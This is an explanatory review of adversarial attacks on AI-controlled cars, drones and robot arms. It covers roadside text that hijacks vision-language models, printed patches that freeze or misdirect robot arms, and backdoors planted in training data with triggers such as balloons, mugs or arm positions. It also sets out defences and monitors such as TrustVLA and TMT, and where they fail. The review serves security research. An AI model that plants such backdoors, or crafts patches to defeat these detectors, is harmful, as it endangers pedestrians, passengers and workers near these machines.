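GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the evidence on its successors is mixed. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* criticises CHAI for testing models with open questions. A model asked what a vehicle should do next has no competing instruction from a user, so it can treat a sign as the instruction. The same paper tested seven models, some newer and some older, and most ignored plain text in the image when the user gave an explicit instruction. However, most of its figures come from image editing, where following a caption is less natural than following a road sign.

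Giving a model an explicit instruction doesn't remove the risk. The robot-arm models had one in every trial, but two of the three still followed more than a quarter of the notes. In an edited street scene from *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, the user told the vehicle to drive ahead, but the model turned right because of a direction on a roadside advertisement. In another scene, the model followed the user's instruction despite a genuine notice that the road was closed. The same study repeated CHAI's rooftop attack on a Qwen model, which chose the roof with people on it. This was a single case, so it gives no success rate.

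The open question about CHAI also seems realistic for some machines. A passenger in a driverless car names a destination but doesn't tell the car what to do at each crossing. The car's software has to query the model for that, and the model's answer is based mainly on the camera image at that moment.

No published study seems to have repeated CHAI on a model trained specifically for driving. Such training might teach a model to put pedestrians' safety above any sign, or it might make the model more likely to obey signs, since obeying them is a large part of driving well. Burbano and colleagues expect that training for a task won't remove the weakness unless it includes attacks, but they left this question for later work. In the closest test, Teymoorianfard and colleagues corrupted the written input to a driving model and left its camera images unchanged. This disturbed the model's planned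 path, but the test doesn't show whether words in the scene would do the same.

General-purpose models are still poor drivers even when nobody attacks them. *DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026) let four recent models control the steering and speed of a real Toyota Corolla on a slow course marked with cones. The car could keep moving while a model was processing. Only GPT-6 Astra finished, on its second attempt, and no other attempt got past the halfway point. A carmaker would therefore be unlikely to put a model like those CHAI tested in sole charge of a car today. Drones are a nearer concern because some commercial flight controllers already let operators connect general-purpose models, and a model needs only one good answer to choose a roof, rather than the long series that driving requires.

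## Printed patches that change how robots move

An adversarial patch is a visible, computed pattern in one part of a scene that can change a robot's behaviour. Unlike a written sign, which works only if the model can read it, a patch needs no words. Researchers have placed printed or simulated patches near robot arms controlled by vision-language-action models (VLAs). A person may see only a colourful square on the table, but the patch can make the arm miss a cup, stop or move in the wrong direction.

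### From an image to a movement

Many of these studies attack OpenVLA, an open model with a simple design. When a user tells a robot arm to put a bowl on a plate, the model processes the instruction with the current camera image and produces seven outputs: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for the change in its rotation, and one for opening or closing it. *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) explains that the model divides each range of movement into 256 bins and chooses one. Software converts these choices, called action tokens, into distances and angles. The arm moves a little, and the camera takes another image.

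Neighbouring bins are so close together that choosing the next one barely changes the arm's movement. An attack on an image classifier succeeds as soon as the label changes, but an attack on a robot has to push the outputs far from the correct ones or keep pushing them in the same direction.

Choosing one token after another is slow, so other VLAs produce continuous values. π0, for example, uses flow matching, which starts with random noise and transforms it in a few steps into a movement that suits the image and the task. RDT uses diffusion, which also starts with noise but removes it gradually. Li and colleagues note that flow matching usually needs fewer steps than diffusion, which helps when a robot has to react quickly.

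Models that predict several movements at once rely even more on each image. OpenVLA-OFT, a variant of OpenVLA, predicts eight movements at a time and carries out 20 per second, so one image determines 0.4 seconds of motion. FastWAM predicts 32 movements from one observation. It is a world action model, which means it also learns to predict how a scene will change.

None of these designs has to generate a description of where the bowl is before the arm reaches for it. Most VLAs learn by imitation, which means training adjusts the model until its movements match those in recorded demonstrations, whether or not anything inside the model resembles a plan that a person could read. Some driving VLAs also generate written reasoning, but a robot arm can work without it.

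An attacker doesn't need a readable plan either. In *One Patch, Many Policies*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) computed a pattern that changes FastWAM's internal values as much as possible just before the model converts them into movements, without specifying a wrong movement or a false description of the scene. In the road-sign experiments, researchers could read GPT-4o's explanation and see that it had detected the pedestrians, but after a patch attack on most VLAs, an investigator would have only the camera images and the movements to examine.

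### How an error carries into the next chunk

As with the warehouse cart, an early error can affect every later step. Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, derive a limit on how far a robot can stray from a reference path in K rounds of looking and moving:

gap ≤ L(αᴷ⁻¹ε₀ + αᴷ⁻²ε₁ + … + εₖ₋₁), where the last term is the error in the final round

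Each ε is the difference between the movement the robot makes in one round and the movement that would have kept it on the reference path. L reflects how strongly these differences affect the scene, and α reflects how much an existing gap can grow or shrink between rounds. If α is 1.2, an error in the first of ten rounds can count about five times as much as the same error in the last. If α is 0.8, the first error has mostly faded by the end. An error is closer to the first case if the robot has knocked over the bowl, and closer to the second if it can reach again.

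Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patch Removal*, measured how much damage remains after a patch disappears. They used LIBERO, a common set of simulated tabletop tasks, and added an adversarial patch covering about 5% of the image to both of the robot's camera views. They removed the patch at different moments and let the same model continue for the remaining time. They also tested a patch with random content, as well as random movement errors as large as those the adversarial patch had caused. In one version, the random errors kept the same direction throughout.

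The table shows how many of the long tasks the robot could still complete. Onset is the point where the patch began to affect movements more than a random patch normally would.

| Patch removed | Adversarial patch | Random patch | Random errors | Random errors in one direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At onset | 77.9% | 94.8% | 97.4% | 92.2% |
| 1 chunk later | 70.7% | 93.3% | 97.3% | 96.0% |
| 2 chunks later | 64.9% | 94.6% | 93.2% | 94.6% |
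| 5 chunks later | 36.2% | 95.7% | 89.9% | 87.0% |

Five chunks take only two seconds. Random errors of the same size did much less damage, so the size of the errors can't explain the result. The adversarial patch probably caused errors that mattered more to the task, such as moving the gripper away as it was about to close. But Wu and colleagues kept the patch at a fixed place in each image. A printed patch would shift and sometimes leave the view of a wrist-mounted camera, so it might take longer to do the same damage.

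### Failure, freezing and forced movement

Making a task fail is the easiest aim, because almost any large error is enough. Wang and colleagues (2024, published at ICCV 2025) designed one attack to push each movement as far as possible from the correct one and another to send the gripper in the wrong direction. With patches computed on a model trained for LIBERO's long tasks, the best version of the first attack made every task fail, and the second made 89.7% fail. The robots failed 23.5% of tasks with no patch and 28.3% with a patch of random noise.

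Some of the patches looked like the joints of a robot arm, as the patches in *VLA-Hijack* later did. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models had seen too few types of robots and camera angles in training and had come to rely on the appearance of one arm.

An attacker may instead want the robot to do nothing. *FreezeVLA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) altered camera images to make a VLA produce an output that means inaction. For OpenVLA this is a "do nothing" token, and for the other two models tested it is the marker that ends a sequence of movements. The attacker can inspect the model and make faint changes across the whole image, but doesn't know what the user will ask.

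An image computed for a single instruction froze OpenVLA in 17.0% of cases. Computing the image for many instructions at once raised the rate to 92.0%, and the full method reached 95.4%. The full method also froze SpatialVLA in 73.3% of cases and π0 in 59.8%. Random noise froze OpenVLA in 8.3% of cases and never froze the other two, so ordinary failures explain little of the effect.

If an attack makes an arm move wrongly, a camera mounted on the arm moves too, and a perturbation computed for the old view may stop working. Freezing the arm avoids this problem because the view stays the same. A frozen arm can also look like one that has finished its task or is on standby, and an emergency stop doesn't help if the danger comes from the arm's failure to move. But the freezing attack alters the whole image, which would normally require access to the camera feed, and the researchers tested it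 only in simulation.

Forcing a chosen movement is harder to prove, because a failed task doesn't show that the robot did what the attacker wanted. Wang and colleagues (2024) also computed patches meant to set one of OpenVLA's seven outputs to zero, for example to stop the arm from moving along one axis. Tasks failed in 67.6% to 99.8% of runs, depending on the output, with the lowest rate for a rotation that many of the tasks don't need. These figures don't show how often the output was zero.

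Liu and colleagues simulated a 25-centimetre square patch that lies under an object on the table. They report that moving the same patch under another object changes which object the robot fails to handle, so the attacker can choose the object but not where it ends up. By contrast, Puthumanaillam and colleagues changed only the text of the instruction, not the images, and counted an attack as successful only if the robot reached the attacker's chosen outcome.

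### Robots that fail without an attack

One of the strongest reported results comes from *Hidden in Plain Sight* (August 2026). Han, Yao and colleagues used an image generator to make patches that look like ordinary pictures, aiming to steer a robot towards a chosen action rather than just make it fail. The attacker does not need access to the model's internals. They submit images and instructions and observe the resulting movements, roughly 200,000 times per patch in the standard test.

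The study defines the attack success rate (ASR) as the share of runs in which the robot fails its task. The table gives this rate for OpenVLA on LIBERO's four task groups.

| Condition | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 15.3% | 11.6% | 20.8% | 46.3% | 23.5% |
| Harmless patch | 27.0% | 38.0% | 26.0% | 67.0% | 39.5% |
| Full access | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
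| No access, "simulated" patch | 100% | 96.0% | 68.0% | 80.0% | 86.0% |
| No access, "physical" patch | 97.0% | 70.0% | 76.0% | 74.0% | 79.3% |

The word "physical" is misleading, because Han and colleagues tested both kinds of patch in simulation. They computed the "physical" one on a model trained with recordings of real robots. The 79.3% is therefore evidence that a patch can transfer from one version of OpenVLA to another, not a success rate for printed patches. Wang and colleagues (2024) use the label the same way.

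If every failed task counts as a successful attack, the attack success rate (ASR) is 39.5% with a harmless patch showing an ordinary picture and 23.5% with no patch. Even without an attack, a robot can drop the bowl or run out of time. The harmless patch is the fairer comparison because, like an adversarial patch, it covers part of the view with something unfamiliar.

The attack still has a large effect after this correction. The robot completed 60.5% of tasks with the harmless patch but only 14.0% with the "simulated" adversarial patch, a reduction of about 77%. For the "physical" patch the reduction is about 66%. The results for long tasks are much less convincing, because 67% of them failed with the harmless patch, compared with 80% and 74% with the two adversarial ones. Han and colleagues also tested a rival method without access to the model's internals. Its average failure rates were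 42.3% and 39.3%, about the same as with the harmless patch.

The no-patch baseline figures match those of Wang and colleagues (2024) to the decimal place in all four groups, so they probably come from that study. If so, part of the difference between the no-patch and harmless-patch results could come from running the tests at different times and under different conditions.

To measure control more directly, Han and colleagues counted the share of steps in which the robot's action matched the attacker's target. It averaged 82.0% with full access and 67.3% without it. With no patch, the robot's normal actions already matched the target in 25.0% of steps. These match rates are much better evidence of targeted freezing than the failure rate. A harmless patch would have been a useful comparison here too, since a confused robot may also stand still more often.

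A random patch, which isn't designed to mislead the model, can hurt one model much more than another, so each model needs its own random-patch baseline. In simulations by Liu and colleagues, FastWAM completed 95.5% of tasks with no patch, 62.25% with a random patch and 32.5% with the more effective of two adversarial patches. The random patch accounted for about half of the loss. On LIBERO's spatial tasks, FastWAM completed slightly more tasks with the other adversarial patch (58%) than with the random one (55%). LaWAM, another world action model, completed 99.0% of tasks with no patch, 92.25% with a random patch and 36.75% with the adversarial patch, so the random patch accounted for little of its loss.

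### Other model designs and less informed attackers

Models that produce continuous movements are vulnerable too. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (September 2026), Yang, Liu and colleagues placed a patterned ball with a three-centimetre radius near a two-armed robot. They computed the pattern by observing the outputs of the models π0 and RDT, without access to their internals. Each of the 13 simulated tasks had an easy version with a clean table and a hard version with varied lighting and irrelevant objects.

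| Model and setting | Success without the ball | Success with the ball |
|---|---|---|
| π0, easy | 75.1% | 36.4% |
| π0, hard | 35.4% | 1.9% |
| RDT, easy | 57.1% | 25.7% |
| RDT, hard | 33.5% | 2.1% |

RDT generates its movements by gradually removing noise, but this didn't clearly protect it. The hard setting, where the table held other irrelevant objects, reduced π0's success even without an attack, by about as much as the ball did in the easy setting. A plain ball might therefore have caused some of the damage, but Yang and colleagues didn't test one. The pattern on the ball probably still matters, because adding the ball to the hard setting removed almost all of the remaining success.

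The ball's effect depended on which cameras had it in view. When only one of the three cameras did, the success rate fell by 14 to 19 percentage points, compared with 31 to 40 when all three did. The wrist cameras mattered more than the overhead camera, probably because they give a close view of the object being grasped. A larger ball was less effective because it often extended beyond the edge of the image.

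An attacker may also know little about what the robot will do. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, June 2026) limits the attacker to the first few images of a task. "Partially observable" refers to this limit, and the patch itself is in full view. The attacker also needs some information from inside the model, such as which parts of the image it weights most.

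The average ASR, again the share of runs that fail, was 81.0% on OpenVLA with the first 30 images of tasks lasting up to 520 steps, and 58.7% with only ten. The attack worked about as well on Hume, a VLA with a different design, averaging 84.2% with 30 images. One of the older attacks in the comparison had an ASR of only 12.0% on long tasks, whereas Wang and colleagues (2024) had reported 46.3% failures on long tasks with no patch. The two studies probably counted different runs or set different time limits, so their success rates aren't directly comparable.

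A model is harder to attack when the attacker can neither inspect nor query it. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) describes a single patch meant to work across different moments, viewpoints and scenes, including on unfamiliar models. When Han and colleagues tried it on π0-FAST, a version of π0 that uses action tokens, the robot failed 26.0% of tasks, compared with 20.8% with a harmless patch. In Liu and colleagues' tests, it reduced LaWAM's success rate to 81.0%, while their own patch, also computed without LaWAM, reduced it to 36.75%. Both comparisons come from researchers presenting a rival attack, but they suggest that patches now transfer between robot models considerably better than before.

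### From simulated tables to working robots

Tests on real robot arms show that these attacks can still work when the patch is printed and viewed by a real camera under ordinary lighting. The tests cover few tasks and are less well controlled than those in simulation.

Wang and colleagues (2024) tested their patch on a UR10e industrial arm with one fixed webcam. In 100 trials of grasping, placing and manipulating objects, the patch succeeded just over 43% of the time, compared with up to 100% in simulation. They do not report how often the same arm failed without the patch. The simulated arm failed in 23.5% of runs with no patch. If the real arm failed as often, about half of the 43% could be ordinary failures.

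Han and colleagues tested a Franka arm on putting a slice of bread in a basket. The arm completed the task when no patch was in view. When they put the printed patch in front of the camera, the arm stopped. It resumed when they took the patch away, and stopped again when they put it back. They also report that a patch made the arm wrongly move forward. The repeated stops within one run are good evidence that the patch, rather than an unlucky grasp, stopped the arm. But they demonstrated this on one task, did not report the number of trials, and compared the patch only with having nothing in front of the camera. Holding up an ordinary picture would have shown whether the patch's pattern mattered.

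Two of the 2026 studies report success rates with and without the attack. Yang and colleagues put a 3D-printed version of their ball near a real two-armed Aloha robot and tested five tasks. Wang and colleagues (2026) mounted an 18-centimetre printed square facing the camera above a ROKAE arm running OpenVLA, and ran 50 trials per condition.

| Real robot and task | Success without the attack | Success with the attack |
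|---|---|---|
| Aloha with π0, five tasks | 60.2% | 28.4% |
| Aloha with RDT, five tasks | 43.2% | 17.6% |
| ROKAE, bottle into a pot | 72% | 12% |
| ROKAE, toy tiger between bowls | 58% | 8% |

Yang and colleagues also report a "transfer rate" of 81% to 82%, which is the fall in success on the real robot as a share of the fall in simulation, not how often the attack succeeded. The drops on the ROKAE arm are too large to be chance, but neither study tested a plain ball or a harmless square, and a random patch lowered the simulated FastWAM robot's success rate by 33 percentage points.

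These arms failed between 28% and 57% of their tasks with no attack, which few businesses would accept from a working robot. A company would probably train a model further on its own tasks and cameras before using it, but that may not remove the weakness to patches. Patches that Wang and colleagues (2024) computed on one version of OpenVLA also caused failures in versions trained for other tasks, in some cases every time. Greater reliability doesn't guarantee resistance either. LaWAM completed almost every simulated task and was barely affected by a random patch, but it failed most tasks with the adversarial one.

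The attacker also has to get a large enough pattern in front of the right camera. Han and colleagues, who had full access to OpenVLA, made patches that had little effect when they covered 1% of the image or less, but caused failures in 77% of runs at 2% and 99% at 5%. A patch of ordinary size can easily fill that much of the view of a camera looking down at a small table. In a warehouse, it would have to be much larger, and staff would be more likely to notice it. They might not be suspicious, though, if it looked like an ordinary picture.

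## Hidden triggers planted during training

Patches and signs work on models that nobody has tampered with, but to plant a backdoor, an attacker must alter the training data or the model's weights. The model then learns a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Because the model has learned to react to the trigger, it can be an ordinary object, such as a mug, rather than a computed pattern.

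The attacker has two aims. Without the trigger, the model should behave like a normal one, and with the trigger, it should do what the attacker chose. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Inject Once Survive Later*, write these aims as:

f†(x) ≈ f₀(x) for ordinary inputs x

f†(x′) = y\* for inputs x′ that contain the trigger

Here f₀ is the original model, f† is the tampered one and y\* is the attacker's chosen action.

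Ordinary testing is likely to miss the trigger because developers measure how often the model succeeds on typical scenes, and the trigger is unlikely to be in any of them. If one scene in 100,000 contained it, a test of 1,000 scenes would have about a 1% chance of including it, and even then the failure would look like an ordinary mistake. High scores offer little reassurance either. *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that its tampered model, whose trigger included graffiti, did better than the original on most ordinary measures.

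### The red balloon

The founding example in driving is BadVLMDriver, from Ni, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models*. They tested a tampered version of LLaVA-1.5 on 100 photographs of people holding balloons, some taken themselves and others found online, and it recommended sudden acceleration in 92% of cases.

The model answered a question about one still image at a time and did not control a car. A recommendation to accelerate counted as a success. In a larger test, Ni and colleagues digitally inserted five kinds of object into 1,000 street images and tried to cause either sudden braking or sudden acceleration. Success rates on two models ranged from 57% to 90%. The balloon worked about as well in real photographs as in edited ones, so the backdoor didn't depend on traces left by the editing.

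They also measured the false-attack rate, the share of images without the trigger that produce the dangerous order. For the balloon and acceleration, the introduction gives 0.3%, but the main results give 1.1%. Either rate could expose the backdoor. A car that queried the model twice a second would receive a false order to accelerate roughly every three minutes at 0.3%, or every 45 seconds at 1.1%. The false orders would probably cluster in similar scenes, but a test driver would be likely to notice them. The other model, MiniGPT-4, gave no false orders to accelerate in the balloon test and still produced the order in 78.7% of cases with the trigger, so a less conspicuous backdoor seems possible.

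The attacker in this scenario is the company that supplies the model, which has full access to its weights and training. Once the car is on the road, the attacker doesn't have to do anything, because a child who happens to carry a balloon across the street could set off the trigger. But an attacker who uses such a common trigger can't choose the victim, and a tester is more likely to find it.

### Reflections and other triggers on the road

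*Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses faint reflections as triggers, like those of a bicycle or a pedestrian in a windscreen. When a reflection appears, the tampered model writes a long, irrelevant passage before answering questions about the scene. The attack is meant to cause harm through delay rather than through a wrong manoeuvre.

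The trigger worked in 0% to 46% of cases, depending on the reflected object, the model and the kind of passage. In one example, the average answer grew from 177 words to 229. If a model wrote 50 words a second, a system that waited for the original 177 words would already be too slow to brake for a pedestrian. The extra text would add about a second, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres. Liu and colleagues measured answer length on a dataset with digitally added reflections, and did not test real reflections or a moving car.

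Other researchers have planted backdoors in different parts of a driving system. *BadDreamer* (2026) targets a video world model, which predicts what the road will look like next. When a certain kind of delivery rider appears, the model predicts a clear road, and the car's path planner relies on that prediction. In *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025), the trigger is a pattern of movement by other cars, so no single image would reveal it. That study tested simulated driving agents trained on a fixed dataset of driving, not VLMs.

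### Robots that fail on cue

*BadVLA* (NeurIPS 2025) introduced a backdoor attack on vision-language-action models. The trigger was a coloured block, a mug or a stick. Tampered versions of OpenVLA completed 93% to 100% of simulated tasks without the trigger and at most 5% with it. Untampered models completed at least 93% with the same objects in view, so the objects themselves did little to disrupt performance. Many patch studies lack this comparison.

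The study combines the attacker's two aims in one attack success rate:

ASR = (1 − sₜ/bₜ) × (sₙ/bₙ), capped at 100%

Here, s is the tampered model's success rate and b is the untampered model's, with the trigger (t) or without it (n). On long tasks with the block, the tampered model succeeded 95.0% of the time without the trigger and never with it, while the untampered model succeeded 96.7% of the time. The ASR was therefore 98.2%. A robot that always failed would score zero because it would not meet the first aim, and two simpler methods in the same study had that result.

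BadVLA makes a robot fail its task but doesn't control what the robot does instead. The arm starts normally and gradually drifts off course. *AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared attacks on three robot models and found that making the robot carry out a whole task chosen by the attacker is harder. BadVLA caused failure in at least 98% of runs on each model. The paper's own attack, BackdoorVLA, produced the chosen sequence of movements in 58.4% of simulated runs on average, ranging from 10% to 100% across groups of tasks.

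BackdoorVLA succeeded in 50% of trials on a real robot arm. One of the attacker's goals was to make the arm put food in a rubbish bin. The trigger combined an object in the scene with a phrase in the user's instruction, so the attacker would also need some influence over what the user typed.

### When the arm's position is the trigger

In the joint-state attack by Guo and colleagues, described earlier, the trigger is the arm's starting position, not anything in the camera's view. They tested five models on five tasks, running 100 trials of each task on an inexpensive 3D-printed arm. The starting position caused failure in 90% to 98% of trials, compared with 36% to 76% for two attacks that used visible triggers.

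In simulation, the visible triggers worked about as well as the joint-state trigger. This supports Guo and colleagues' explanation that visual triggers are less reliable in real rooms because light and viewing angle change, while joint readings stay much the same. However, their main comparison doesn't include an untampered model that starts from the trigger position, so some of the failures could come from an awkward starting position.

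Guo and colleagues tried three standard defences, and none helped much. Two of these target how the model processes images, so they were unlikely to stop a trigger that isn't in the image. With the camera images compressed to half quality, the attack still succeeded 86% of the time. A factory could instead compare the arm's position with an approved starting position before each task. This check would be inexpensive, but it would have to be strict because the researchers chose trigger positions close to the normal one.

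An organisation that publishes robot recordings could use the same mechanism legitimately, by planting a harmless response to a secret position and then testing whether someone else's model had learned from its data. Guo and colleagues tested this idea and identified the correct position among several candidates 97.3% of the time.

### How an attacker could reach the training

Robot developers depend heavily on data and models from other organisations. According to the survey by Li and colleagues, the Open X-Embodiment collection combines about a million demonstrations from 21 institutions, and OpenVLA's developers used 970,000 of them to train the model. Anyone can download the model's weights, and companies without enough computing power may pay an outside service to adapt them.

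Poisoning the largest collections would take considerable effort. AttackVLA altered 4% of its training data. The same share of OpenVLA's data would be almost 39,000 recordings, which a single contributor would struggle to slip in unnoticed. The small datasets that companies use to adapt a model are easier targets. Guo and colleagues altered only ten of the 100 recordings for each task. Inspection may also miss altered recordings, because one attack described in the survey, Clean-Action, leaves the action labels unchanged.

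An attacker who supplies the weights needs no access to the user's data, but the backdoor then has to survive the user's training. The evidence on whether it does is mixed. Ni and colleagues found that further training on 3,000 clean images almost eliminated a driving backdoor triggered by a football. They considered this too much work for a carmaker that buys its model, but one that adapts the model to its own cameras might do similar training anyway.

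Zhou and colleagues designed their attack, INFUSE, to survive when users later train the tampered model on clean data. After such training, its attack success rate (ASR) was 95.3% on the LIBERO simulated tasks and 79.8% on a real robot arm. BadVLA's ASR fell to 31.7% and 36.6% in the same tests, although its developers had reported averages above 90% after retraining.

The two studies retrained different models in different ways, and Zhou and colleagues had an interest in showing that the older attack was weak. However, another group, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026), reproduced INFUSE in *TrustVLA*, and the trigger still reduced the robot's success to zero after clean training. A company therefore can't assume that adapting a downloaded model will remove a backdoor.

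These are all laboratory demonstrations, and none of the studies documents a backdoor in a robot or car in commercial use. An attacker could realistically supply a model, since people routinely download weights, but how often attackers would do so is unknown.

### Finding and removing a backdoor

Obscuring fine detail in the images does little to stop these attacks. BadVLA's attack success rate stayed at 97.7% after heavy image compression and 94.1% after strong noise was added. Researchers have therefore started to monitor what happens inside the model while the robot works.

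Fu and colleagues found that a robot model's internal uncertainty normally varies across the image but becomes almost uniform when a trigger is present. Their defence, TrustVLA, combines this and related signs into a score and compares it with a threshold based on normal runs. If the score exceeds the threshold, TrustVLA covers small regions of the image to find one that, when hidden, brings the score back to the threshold or below. It then fills that region with plausible background and lets the robot continue. If no region qualifies, the system switches to a fail-safe mode.

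In simulation, the TrustVLA defence detected 1,989 of 2,000 runs with BadVLA's trigger and raised no false alarms in 2,000 normal runs. The trigger made the robot fail every time without the defence, but with TrustVLA the robot lost only 7.0% of its normal success rate under BadVLA and 2.2% under INFUSE.

Fu and colleagues also tested two tasks on a real arm, with 30 runs for each condition.

| Model and condition | Strawberries into a bowl | Stacking blocks |
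|---|---|---|
| Untampered model | 26 | 30 |
| Tampered, no trigger | 17 | 28 |
| Tampered, trigger present | 1 | 1 |
| Tampered, trigger present, TrustVLA on | 15 | 24 |

The defence restored most of the performance lost to the trigger. Even without the trigger, the tampered model did much worse with the strawberries, so an ordinary test might have raised suspicion in this case.

TrustVLA looks for a small visible trigger, so it isn't designed for a joint-state backdoor or a trigger spread across the whole image. The user also needs access to the model's internal values. A later detector, *TMT* (2026), learns from normal runs what those values look like and how they change from one layer of the model to the next. It was fitted on three simulated tasks and tested on seven others. The tests covered BadVLA; GoBA, in which an object redirects the robot to the attacker's goal; and DropVLA, which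 makes the gripper open.

| Attack | TMT, detected | TMT, false alarms | TrustVLA, detected | TrustVLA, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | 100% | 0.6% | 100% | 0.6% |
| GoBA | 83.4% | 8.6% | 18.0% | 50.9% |
| DropVLA | 73.6% | 0% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

The developers of a rival method ran this comparison after the fact, but it suggests that a defence can work almost perfectly on the attacks used to design it and still miss others. GoBA is hard to detect because each movement looks normal and only the goal is wrong.

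Detection speed matters as well as accuracy. For DropVLA, TMT's first alarm came on average 5.7 decisions after the trigger appeared. If each decision controls 0.4 seconds of movement, as in the OpenVLA-OFT setup described earlier, the delay is more than two seconds, long enough that the robot may already have dropped what it was holding.

TMT also chooses which layer to monitor only after it confirms a first backdoor incident on a familiar task. Until then, it relies on its other component, which alone detected just 15.2% of DropVLA runs on unfamiliar tasks. On a real robot arm, TMT detected every GoBA run with no false alarms, but so did a much simpler anomaly detector, so that test is little evidence of the more complex method's value.

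Removing the backdoor would be better than monitoring it indefinitely. *When Attention Betrays* (2026) proposes reconstructing the model's internal representation of the image to erase a trigger's effect. TMT's developers retrained tampered models to act the same with or without the trigger. With the trigger in view, success rose from almost zero to between 92.2% and 95.5%, and normal performance changed by at most 2.2 percentage points. But this retraining requires pairs of scenes that match except for the trigger, so the defender has to know what the trigger is.

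## When a wrong action causes real harm

A model's wrong output causes harm only if software or a machine acts on it, the error lasts long enough to matter, the other safeguards miss it, and the action comes at a moment when it can do damage. For example, a car that overlooks a stop sign breaks the law, but it won't hit anyone if the junction is empty.

### The chain from output to harm

Let W stand for a wrong output, E for its execution, L for its lasting long enough, G for its getting past the other safeguards, and D for a situation in which the action does damage. The probability that one encounter with an attack ends in harm is then

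P(harm) = P(W) × P(E | W) × P(L | W, E) × P(G | W, E, L) × P(D | W, E, L, G)

The vertical bar means "given". Each factor is a probability among only the cases where all the earlier events happened, so it can differ a lot from the overall rate. For example, most junctions have nobody crossing at any one moment, but an attacker who puts a false sign beside a school gate makes D far more likely.

In an example with invented figures, a false sign makes a car's model give a wrong command in 75% of encounters. In 60% of those cases, the car follows the command long enough to be dangerous and no safeguard steps in. Someone is in the way in 20% of these dangerous cases. The probability of harm is 0.75 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.09 per encounter, although a study of the model alone would report an attack success rate of 75%. Over ten independent encounters, the probability of at least one harmful outcome would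 be 1 − (1 − 0.09)¹⁰, or about 0.61.

Encounters are seldom independent. Ten cars with the same software that pass the same sign in the same light will tend to have the same outcome. In the extreme case, 9% of such signs cause harm every time and the rest never do. The risk of at least one harm is then 9% whether a sign is encountered once or ten times, but a harmful sign encountered ten times causes harm ten times. Encounters also depend on how people react to earlier ones, since somebody would probably take the sign down after the first crash.

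The *AgentHijack* tests of computer-use agents measure the early part of the chain. Their results, written as conditional probabilities, multiply to about 0.20 (0.845 × 0.56 × 0.43). The tests don't measure D, because changing a setting on a test machine harms no one. Benchmarks that count predicted clicks measure only W.

### Stop signs in a complete driving system

Researchers have attacked stop signs for years by covering parts of them with stickers computed to fool a self-driving car's object detector, the component that finds signs, cars and people in each camera image. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) noted that earlier studies had counted the images in which the detector failed but had not measured whether a car would then run the sign.

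Researchers printed altered signs from three earlier attacks and filmed them at distances from 45 metres down to four. They used the films to measure how often each of four detectors missed the signs at each distance. They then drove a simulated car towards a stop sign and deleted detections of the sign at the same rates. The rest of the car's software was realistic, with an object tracker, a planner from Baidu's Apollo driving system and standard controllers.

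The average share of missed detections ranged from 5.2% to 71.2%, depending on the attack and the detector. But the car never ran the stop sign in ten runs of each combination at each tested speed from 25 to 35 mph.

The 71.2% figure overstates that attack's effect because it averages over all distances up to 45 metres, and the detector never found even an ordinary stop sign beyond 20 metres. Over the same distances, it missed the ordinary sign about 66% of the time on average.

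The tracker explains most of the rest. It links detections from one image to the next, starts to follow an object after a few detections in a row, and drops it only after a run of misses. The attacks worked best on distant signs, but at 30 mph the car needed only about 15 metres to stop. Between 15 and 20 metres from the sign, one detector still found the altered sign in 90.4% of images. If each image has an independent 10% chance of a miss, a tracker that drops an object after six misses in a row has about a one in a million chance of losing the sign over any given six images.

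As with the warehouse cart, real errors are probably less independent than those in the simulation, which deleted detections at random within each distance band. Long runs of misses may therefore be more common on a real road.

The zero result is also specific to those attacks. When Wang and colleagues redesigned them to account for braking and tracking, the car ran the sign in about 70% of runs on average. The results also depended on the car's settings. With gentle braking at 35 mph, one of the original attacks caused violations in 20% of runs under one alternative tracker setting and 50% under another. With hard braking it caused none, because the car didn't have to respond as early.

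An older attack, which uses a pattern printed on a T-shirt to hide the wearer from pedestrian detectors, caused collisions in simulation without any redesign. Averaged over three detectors, the car hit the pedestrian in about 7% of runs at 25 mph, 53% at 30 mph and 80% at 35 mph. A faster car has to detect a person from further away, where the pattern tends to work best. So the protection tracking gives depends on the car's speed, its brakes and the distance at which the attack works.

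### Commercial cars that remember signs

Some of the same researchers later tested commercially sold cars. For *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, published at the NDSS security conference in 2025, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) borrowed or rented four popular models from 2023 and 2024. They used publicly available detectors to design stickers, put them on stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs, and drove each car past the signs at 5 mph on the roof of a car park. An attack succeeded if the dashboard failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

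Of 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and substitute detector, two succeeded (6.67%). The original papers reported an average success rate of 51.6% for attacks on unfamiliar detectors. Published rates were also a poor guide to which attack would work. One method with a reported rate of 89.8%, whose developers had fooled a commercial car, failed on all four models. Another, with a reported rate of 18.9%, hid the stop sign from one car in every run.

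These results also show that repeated encounters can be far from independent. Wang and colleagues ran each combination three times, and its result never changed. If every run had had an independent 6.67% chance of success, about 19% of the combinations would have succeeded at least once. Only two combinations (6.67%) did, and both succeeded in all three runs.

The researchers then showed each stationary car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and drove on. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present until they had passed the place where it had stood. Ordinary object tracking typically drops a hidden object within three seconds.

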